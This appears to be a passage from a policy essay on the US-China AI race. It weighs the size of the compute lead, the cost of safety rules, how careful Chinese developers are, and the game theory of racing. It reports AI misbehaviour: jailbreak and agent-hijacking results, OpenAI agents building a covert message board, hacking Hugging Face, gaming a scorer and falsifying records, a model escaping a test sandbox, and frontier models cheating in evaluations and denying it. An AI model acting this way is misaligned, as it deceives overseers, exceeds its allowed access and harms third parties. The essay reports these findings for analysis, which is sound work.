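If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, America could win a contest over models that was not China's main concern. Chinese industry installs robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and China also leads in energy infrastructure and AI patents. Private investment in AI, however, is 23 times as large in the United States as in China.

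Bauschard would ask whether any claimed lead helps with attack or defence, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the country can deploy it at scale, and whether it will last beyond the other side's next release. He points out that besides software, a drone needs minerals, a factory and trained engineers, which a better model doesn't supply.

This objection is strong for ordinary military and economic competition. It gets weaker as AI becomes more powerful, because a sufficiently capable system might design the factories and find ways round the shortages. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have good reason to care most about a lead in models. But they also have the most reason to worry that racing for that lead will end in losing control of the system.

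### What caution costs

Alexander tried to estimate how much of its lead a democracy would lose by passing the AI safety bills under discussion in 2025. These would have required companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with things like biological weapons. He guessed that the testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, or about 0.1% of the at least $25 billion needed to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. A tenfold compute advantage would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

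If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and each doubling is worth as much time as any other, that loss is equivalent to three to six days.

Alexander considers the objection that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply costs by about 2.6 and cut the advantage to less than fourfold, which on the same assumptions would use up five to ten months of the lead. He answers that export policy matters far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large chip sales. By this reasoning, anyone who opposes safety rules because of China but supports selling it chips has their priorities backwards.

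He also suggests that some safety rules would lengthen the lead. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

The more serious objection is that these rules are mild. Alexander's estimate shows that America can afford to test its models and publish the results. It doesn't show that America can afford the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research, let alone the many years that the AI Futures Project thinks necessary. The measured lead is also shorter than the one Alexander assumed. If companies stopped improving their models for three months, that could cost somewhere between a third and three-quarters of a lead of four to eight months. (Testing a finished model before its release costs less, since the company can get on with the next one in the meantime.)

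The case for racing is weaker if the American lead is either long or very short. With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, American companies could spend many months on safety and still be first, so they wouldn't need to race. With a lead of only a few weeks, they would have to give up nearly all caution to stay ahead, and a single good Chinese release might beat them anyway. Full speed makes most sense somewhere in between, where a few months could decide who reaches advanced AI first.

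The present lead may be in that range, which is the best argument for urgency. But the rule of 19 November tests whether America can lengthen its lead by slowing China, and it would be odd to accept a much greater risk of catastrophe before seeing the result. A very long lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

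## Whether the rival would be less careful

A careless rival could cause a catastrophe without wanting to dominate anyone. Carelessness is therefore a separate reason to fear the rival's victory, and it has little to do with authoritarianism, since a careless democracy would be just as dangerous. In the earlier notation, the claim is that *a*, the chance of catastrophe if the rival is first, is higher than *d*, the chance if the democracy is first.

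The case for racing depends heavily on how much less careful the rival would be. In the worked example the rival was somewhat less careful, and racing was the better policy if *V*, the value of life under the rival, was below about 0.53. If the rival were as careful as the democracy, that threshold would fall to about 0.47, a fairly small change. But if the rival's AI ended in catastrophe 80% of the time when the democracy raced and 60% of the time when it held back, racing would be better at any *V* below 1. Even someone who thought Chinese control only slightly worse than American control would then have a reason to race.

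People who call China less careful could mean that its companies take fewer precautions, that its government demands less of them, or that both worry about the wrong dangers. A country could easily do well on one of these and badly on another.

### How Chinese models handle harmful requests

The usual evidence is about companies. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that, as of the previous year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A company may run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders have no reason to trust a company that publishes nothing.

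The best-known comparison concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to ignore its training to refuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker tries to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

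The US commerce secretary used these results to announce that "American AI dominates", so some suspicion is reasonable. But other testers have found similar weaknesses. *Security Stress Test*, by researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly. Low-skill attackers still got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, which found that the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models.

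More recent results are mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave a newer Chinese model 30 clearly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and no public hijacking attack worked on it. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, and it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own. The same month, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

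These comparisons aren't quite like for like. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models as customers get them, including any filters their developers had added, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It acknowledged that the Chinese companies' online services might have performed differently. Testing the downloaded models is a fair way to measure the danger to the public, because anyone else can download them and strip out their safeguards. It is less fair as a measure of the companies' safety efforts, although releasing a capable model that nobody can recall is itself a risky decision.

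### Refusing requests and staying under control

A model that answers 94% of malicious requests is doing what people ask, which is alarming if they ask about nerve gas but is almost the opposite of loss of control. A perfectly obedient model would fail the jailbreak test, and a model could pass it by refusing every harmful request and still pursue its own goals. Hijacking is a little closer to loss of control because the agent acts against its user, but the agent is still following another person's orders.

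Strict refusals can also hinder defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The two kinds of safety are probably related. A company that can't get its model to refuse reliably may also struggle to shape the rest of its behaviour. But this evidence is indirect, and tests of whether models deceive people, cheat or escape from closed environments would be better. Chinese models do misbehave in these ways. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions on an environment where the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it.

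Some Chinese researchers are looking for this sort of behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and examines how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memories. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a recent DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can be "untrustworthy". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that surveys Chinese safety work, reported in 2025 that China's output of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Anthropic agrees that more Chinese researchers are worried, but says that Chinese companies' safety practices still fall short of American ones.

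### What the Chinese state requires

China's government is not lax about AI. Since 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion. The rules also require the output to uphold "core socialist values". Thorbecke calls Chinese regulation burdensome, and argues that American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing.

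Much of this strictness concerns politics. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot can evidently restrict its model when it has a strong reason to. But rules that make a company careful about its chatbot's political answers to Chinese users won't necessarily make it careful about what an agent does on a computer network.

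Chinese regulators have also addressed loss of control directly. A 2024 framework, drawn up under the cyberspace regulator's guidance, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of "preventing loss of control". In the third version, released in September 2026, the regulators wrote that AI had already shown a "self-accelerating trend".

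These frameworks mostly state principles. Regulators were more specific in the guidelines on AI agents they issued in May 2026. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. Unlike Amodei, China hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Observers abroad can judge what officials have written more easily than how strictly they enforce it.

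### Which dangers worry Beijing

Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear uncontrollable AI. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no other organisation in China can challenge it, and an AI system that ignored the Party's orders would be a very serious challenge. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

Human extinction isn't usually Beijing's top concern about AI. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that didn't mention extinction. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could destroy social stability, followed by cyberthreats that would make it easier to steal sensitive data. Chen also warned that American models such as Claude Mythos Preview could endanger China's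 critical infrastructure. Anthropic gives a similar warning about a Chinese equivalent.

Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a much starker essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

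It is less clear that the essay signals a change of policy. As jacquesthibs notes, some may read it as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for AI development to slow down. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". A few days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's official record of their meeting gives little more detail.

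Chinese companies are openly pursuing AI that improves itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Amodei says that such work has started at Anthropic too, though he thinks it should proceed "very carefully, if at all".

The attitude of Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, is more worrying. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so they could "also feel the risks". He acknowledged the need for balance, but if other executives think as he does, Chinese companies may not take loss of control seriously until they have models capable of it.

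### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents escaping control happened at an American company, OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent six days there investigating it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was meant to be isolated from the others. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could communicate through an internal system for installing software, and one agent set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

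The agents organised large joint projects to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

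The agents didn't need to do any of this, even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they held back because they thought the scorer would check how they got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

The investigation involved so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read it, and they describe that AI as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit worrying that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

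According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI let outsiders examine more than a thousand transcripts and publish their findings, and Anthropic has since committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access. This openness is valuable, but it makes American companies look worse than those that keep their failures secret. Chinese developers may have had similar incidents that outsiders never heard about.

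### How often models cheat

Cheating is common among the best American models. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute defines cheating as taking an action that is prohibited or outside the scope of the task in order to reach a goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when testers questioned them afterwards.

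In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which treats cheating on ordinary tasks as a sign of loss-of-control risk. The testers ran models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had been asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range of results:

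| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The open-weight models, which anyone can download, came from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). So the Chinese models cheated much more than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but less than two American models did. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

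OpenAI's model came first on 25 ordinary tasks less than five months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have fixed a great deal in that time, or such tasks may be unable to show what a thousand agents would do together, or both.

These results complicate the racing argument because the chance that a democracy's AI ends in catastrophe depends on which of its companies builds advanced AI first. The differences among American models are larger than the gap between the Chinese models and the best American ones. A defender of racing can point out that the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have the models that cheat least, but a government that tells all its companies to hurry can't choose which one wins.

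### What can be compared

Outsiders can give Chinese and American models the same requests and tasks, and count how often each model refuses, follows a hijacker's instructions or cheats. They can also compare what the companies publish. They can't easily compare what happens inside the companies, such as whether a manager delays a release after a bad test result. And no one can yet observe how a Chinese company would behave if it had a model as capable as the best American ones.

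The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic about misuse. The evidence on loss of control is much more limited and comes mostly from models that are less capable than the leading American ones. A moderate difference in risk, like the one in the worked example, is plausible. But there is no good evidence that the difference is large enough to justify a democracy racing even if it expected Chinese rule to be nearly as good as its own.

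How careful a country's developers are can also depend on the competition they face. Thorbecke writes that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and a company facing that much competition has a reason to skip a slow test. Amodei says that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom" on safety. A close race between the two countries would add to the pressure. If Chinese developers test less because they are trying to catch up with America, then the race is partly causing the carelessness that people cite as a reason to race.

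## The symmetry objection: the rival can use the same argument

People in China can defend their work on AI with the same argument that Americans use against them. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, came close to doing so on his personal blog on 13 September 2026. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his reasons for continuing anyway. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would still improve and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He added that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

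Zhang rightly calls the comparison abhorrent. Liu was also speaking for himself, and DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. But he makes the familiar argument that somebody worse will build it anyway.

The symmetry objection is that if a rival's racing justifies ours, our racing equally justifies the rival's. People who raise it may mean any of three things:

- **Consistency.** If "they will build it, and they are worse" justifies us, it justifies anyone who sincerely believes it of us.
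- **Self-made necessity.** A country can't justify racing by pointing to a threat that its own racing produced.
- **Evidence of bias.** If people on each side find the argument compelling, they have some reason to suspect that they believe it because of the side they are on.

### Whether both sides can be right

A defender of racing has a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. The argument requires that the rival's victory would actually be much worse, not just that someone believes it would be. If Chinese control of advanced AI really would be much worse than American control, then the argument justifies the Americans in racing, and the Chinese are mistaken when they use it.

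Theologians worked through the same problem for war. In the sixteenth century, Victoria (now usually spelled Vitoria) examined in *The Second Relectio* whether Spain could defend its conquests in the Americas under the law of war. He held that a prince's belief in his own cause is not always enough to make a war just. If it were, most wars would be just on both sides, since princes nearly always believe in their causes, and even the Turks could justly attack Christians, because they thought they were serving God. He thought a war could be just on both sides only when one side was in the right and the other fought in good faith out of "invincible ignorance", a mistake it could not have corrected. Such ignorance excuses the people who fight for the wrong side, but it does not make their cause good.

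Victoria also used symmetry to rule out some causes. A prince may not go to war to enlarge his empire, because his enemy could have the same reason. Both sides would then be innocent, and neither could lawfully kill the other. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends racing by appealing to national advantage. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he gives the Chinese government as good a reason to race as he gives his own. The claim that the rival is worse avoids this problem, because two countries can't each be much worse than the other.

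But people on the two sides may not be making opposite claims. McMahan argues in *Just Cause for War* that both sides in a war can have a just cause. For example, one country might be resisting an invasion while the invader is trying to stop a massacre there. Similarly, Liu and Amodei could each be right about the danger he describes. Liu wants advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. He didn't say that the Communist Party should control it. Amodei fears the Party, though he also lists AI companies among the threats.

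Americans and the Chinese each have good reason to fear domination by the other. Both countries can avoid it, but they come into conflict when each tries to do so by getting far ahead, which only one can do. So if both have a just cause, that cause supports an arrangement in which neither can dominate the other, and gives much less support to racing by either side.

A further problem with allowing only the better side to race is that governments can act only on their beliefs about which side is better. In practice, the rule permits any government to race if it sincerely believes it is the better one. If both believe this, both race, and everyone else bears the risk. For much the same reason, we don't let people punish criminals privately. Some would punish the right person, but a rule that allowed them to do so would also allow revenge by people who were sure but mistaken.

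A defender of racing can reply that the United States isn't making rules for China. Chinese leaders won't decide whether to race based on which moral principle Americans accept, so if Americans gave up a sound argument, Chinese leaders could still use an unsound one. I think this reply mostly succeeds. The consistency objection shows that a country needs good evidence as well as sincerity, but not that a country with strong evidence must hold back. Victoria set a demanding standard for rulers, requiring them to examine the justice of a war with great care and to hear out those who opposed it.

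Consistency also limits what Americans can infer from China's behaviour. If a decent country might race because it fears its rival, then Chinese racing is only weak evidence that China wants to dominate anyone. An American who cites China's racing as proof of bad intentions has to explain why American racing doesn't prove the same about the United States.

### A threat of one's own making

Suppose John Geary, the magistrate who blew up a house to save San Francisco from fire, had started the fire himself. His plea of necessity would seem outrageous. But once the fire was spreading, blowing up the house might still have been his best option.

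In the standard discussion of such cases, *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, the legal scholar Robinson (1985) proposes judging the two acts separately. Geary would keep his defence for the explosion, because the law shouldn't discourage anyone from saving a town. He would be liable for starting the fire, and the seriousness of his liability would depend on what he intended or foresaw when he lit it. If he had lit it to have an excuse for destroying the house, he would be responsible for destroying the house too.

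According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, criminal law is usually harsher and refuses the defence to people who contrived the need for it, on the principle that they have "unclean hands". Most theorists would instead grant the defence and punish the contriving. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical puzzle, because someone can be blameless for what he does now and culpable for the earlier act that made it necessary.

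The theorists' approach seems right for AI, because the people whom a Chinese victory would endanger are mostly not the people who provoked China. If American companies and officials started the race, that is a reason to blame them, but people in Taiwan shouldn't lose their protection because of it, just as San Francisco shouldn't be left to burn because its magistrate set the fire. So even if American racing produced the Chinese threat, the United States could still be justified in responding to it.

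Unlike a fire, which starts once, a race is a long series of moves. Each American advance may be a response to the last Chinese one and a cause of the next. A government that races this year because of the threat its racing produced last year is also helping to produce next year's threat. On Robinson's view, it can plead necessity for responding to the existing threat, but it must answer for helping to cause the next one, at least if it could foresee how the rival would respond. It therefore has to count that response among the harms of racing, and can't treat each new Chinese model as an emergency it had no part in causing.

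It is hard to say how much of China's AI effort America caused. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That was five years before ChatGPT and the first broad American controls on advanced AI chips. The announcement came a year after AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo's win made a great impression in China. DeepMind wasn't racing China at the time, so a foreign success can spur a country on even when nobody is trying to beat that country. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to develop AI, as American ones do.

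Still, American policy has probably made the contest more urgent and more hostile. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a narrative, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. It traces the export controls partly to the idea that restricting chips is a way to govern AI, and partly to the choice of China as the main target. Zhang reports that Chinese technologists used to think they shared utopian hopes and business sense with their American counterparts. They are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War, and their reaction is "furious — and, increasingly, radical". Zhang's evidence is about engineers and online commenters, and China's leaders may think differently.

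American companies also add to the threat without changing anyone's motives. Because Chinese developers partly copy American models, a company that hurries to stay ahead of China may be bringing forward the Chinese system it fears.

China's own conduct also weakens its case. If Chinese companies copied American models on a large scale, they helped provoke the restrictions that Chinese officials now cite as proof of American hostility.

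### When both sides are convinced

Most people think a dangerous technology is safer in their own country than in a hostile one. They would probably think so whether or not it was true, so their belief is poor evidence that their country is safer.

People's belief that their own country is better than its rival is poor evidence that it is. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in any pair of rivals, 95% of people in the better country think their side is better, and 85% of people in the worse country think the same about theirs. If someone knows nothing else about the two countries and starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be the better one, finding herself convinced that hers is better should raise her confidence from 50% to only about 53% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85)).

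But people know other things about the United States and China. A well-informed Brazilian with no stake in the contest could read the leaked documents from Xinjiang, note that Americans can vote out their president, and conclude that Chinese control would be worse, so one needn't be American to reach that conclusion. An opinion also deserves more trust if it has survived open criticism than if nobody could safely challenge it. Critics of racing publish freely in the United States, so Americans can hear the case against their own side. Such discussion is more dangerous in China. While describing how AI might lead to communism, Liu broke off to say that he was worried about the censors.

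So Americans who suspect they are biased should still keep a judgment they can support with evidence of this kind, but they should be much less sure of judgments for which the evidence is thin, such as what Chinese leaders would do if America slowed down, or how carefully American companies will behave under pressure. The case for racing also depends on those judgments, and they are the ones that patriotism and money can most easily bias. Amodei and Liu disagree about almost everything, but each has concluded that the world will be better off if his own employer stays near the frontier.

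People also tend to see their own side's reasons as sincere and the other side's as tactics. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarianism, thinks AI will greatly increase national power, and therefore wants democracies to dominate AI. The man, who had worked around AI for years, was baffled and asked whether that was really the whole explanation. Zhang says that political analysts in Beijing look for American motives in balance sheets and opinion polls, and often miss sincere conviction.

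### The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay

Amodei's call to slow down gave both sides ample reason for suspicion. His essay of 12 September asked American companies to pace their work and the US government to hold China back. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei wanted the government to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He wrote that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, which he called the period when AI would matter most to geopolitics.

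China's foreign ministry gave the official reply two days later. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, China's commerce ministry had accused America of seeking "technological hegemony". Stan mistakenly presents this as a response to the essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was answering American accusations of distillation, which it called a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models. Beijing already saw a campaign against Chinese AI when the essay appeared, and read the essay as part of it.

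The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), added that shutting China out of AI innovation would make loss of control more likely. Global Times also interviewed Chinese experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by trying to slow China down while admitting that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and would gain from restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company whose product seems likely to decide the future of civilisation gets a higher valuation and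 more political influence. He also thought the long-term risks deserved serious attention.

A state newspaper chose these experts, but their points are reasonable, and some American investors and commentators were making similar accusations. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, described China's difficulty more neutrally. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (ABC News).

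Amodei's position makes more sense given his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He sees chip controls as a way to gain time for caution. He also told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too (The Straits Times). Restricting a rival is also consistent with negotiating with it. In the 1970s, the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while embargoing advanced technology to it.

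Xiang was therefore right that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment, but wrong to call this a contradiction. Amodei had stated the containment aim openly, so it was not a hidden agenda. The accusation that safety was only a pretext is harder to believe, because Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not other companies did the same, which a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors had no need to offer.

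Even so, the offer was understandably unattractive in Beijing. Suppose a Chinese company were ahead, and its chief executive asked his government to cut off America's supply of an essential component during the most important years. He promises that China will use the extra time to be careful, and hopes that America will cooperate later. Few people in Washington would see this as a safety proposal, even if he were sincere.

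The Soviet Union signed those treaties when its nuclear forces were roughly equal to America's. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would agree to a deal that left it permanently in second place. They propose that America threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual slowdown. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer suggests that Beijing probably refused for geopolitical reasons and might reconsider once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The warning about human survival that the Party journal *Qiushi* published two months later gives his view some support.

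### Similar arguments, unequal governments

Two governments can make the same argument without being morally equal, just as a jury can believe one defendant's plea of self-defence and reject another's. Anthropic says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because that regime is the most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarianism. A Chinese official couldn't truthfully say the same of the American government, even after the recent weakening of checks on the president.

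Yet the better of two countries can still look dangerous to the other. An American who rightly fears a Chinese victory should expect Chinese officials to fear an American one about as much, and to act on that fear. Telling them America can be trusted won't help much, since they would say the same about China. They might take more notice of limits they could check for themselves.

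## Whether racing makes the rival race

An American decision to race could help start a race with China, because Chinese leaders can see much of what the United States does and could respond to it. People who argue for racing usually assume that China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does, so the only choice left is whether to get there first.

### When racing is always the better choice

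Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, described earlier, is the simplest model of the case for racing. The first column below repeats its payoffs, and the other columns show how they revise those payoffs as they work through their objections. Each number is one nation's payoff, and both nations face the same game. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Case for racing | Add the dangers of a race | Doubt the prize | Add the gains from cooperation |
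|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Nation races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. If each nation chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, neither has a reason to care what the other is thinking.

Real governments watch each other, though. Suppose China would certainly race if America did, but might hold back if America held back. America then gets 2 by racing. If it holds back, it gets 3 if China follows and 0 if China races anyway. Taking the numbers literally, holding back is better if there is more than a two-thirds chance that China would follow. So even with payoffs that favour racing, the conclusion that America should race depends on assuming that its choice won't affect China's.

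Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first revision lowers the payoff when both nations race, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. This makes the race worse but doesn't change anyone's choice, since a nation whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They then lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, which could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They say racing is then no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance, because a nation whose rival holds back does equally well whether or not it races.

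Only the last revision gives a nation a positive reason to hold back, and it is the most questionable. The payoff of 5 includes benefits such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, which two countries wouldn't fully get by each going slowly on its own. They would need something close to an agreement, and many supporters of racing doubt the countries could reach one.

### When the choice depends on trust

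In the last column, a nation does better by holding back if its rival holds back (5 against 3) and by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both nations prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but either might race out of fear that the other will.

How sure of the rival does a nation need to be? If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one-third. For any trust dilemma, the threshold is

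*L* / (*L* + *G*)

where *L* is what a nation loses by holding back, instead of racing too, when the rival races. *G* is what it gains by holding back, instead of racing alone, when the rival holds back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use more lopsided payoffs: 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, *L* is 1 and *G* is 8, so a nation should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

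That conclusion holds only if a race is nearly as bad as losing one. If holding back alone meant permanent subjugation and scored −100 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 93%. So two officials could agree that they face a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether to race.

Racing does more damage in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it changes what the rival has reason to do. Each sign that America is racing makes Chinese leaders less confident that America would hold back if they did. Once their confidence falls below the threshold, they have good reason to race too, and American officials can point to this as proof that they were right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of such a self-fulfilling prophecy. They take no position on whether a nation should race against an opponent certain to race regardless, because they don't think any real opponent is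 like that.

### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that a race would therefore be extremely dangerous.

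Racing could lead to war. A superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it could defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw one coming would therefore have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways that America might avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, so America wouldn't need to race either. America might keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for caution. Better security against spies wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to attack the project.

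Losing control would also be especially dangerous. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat its owner's too. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve so quickly that no rival could keep up, leaving engineers very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which creates the danger of an AI-enabled coup described earlier.

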